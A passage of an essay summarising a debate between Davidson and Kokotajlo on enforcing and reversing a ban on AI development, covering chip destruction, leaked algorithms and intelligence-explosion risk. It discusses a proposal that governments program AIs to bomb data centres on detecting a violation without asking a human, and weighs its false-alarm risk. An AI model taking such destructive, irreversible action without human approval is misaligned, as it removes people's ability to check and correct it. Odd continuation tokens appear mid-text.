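Davidson and Kokotajlo each identify a real obstacle to reversal. Destroying chips is technically possible but politically difficult, while a published algorithm can't be withdrawn even if governments want it to be. Davidson agrees that software is more likely to leak to secret projects. He suggests better security, and favouring algorithms that work only with large amounts of compute or on specialised hardware. He isn't sure which approach is safer. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with Davidson's version.

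Their disagreement matters less to people who already expect disaster. As Davidson points out, if an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to cause extinction, making it faster can hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, building the hardware could create the danger.

Davidson also suggests a way round governments' reluctance to act. As the hardware accumulated, governments could program highly reliable AIs to re-impose the ban by bombing data centres when they detected a violation, without asking a human. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the economy. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be almost 10%. Countries would also have to trust the AIs' judgement on the same kind of disputed evidence that makes lifting a ban difficult, with less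 time to check it.
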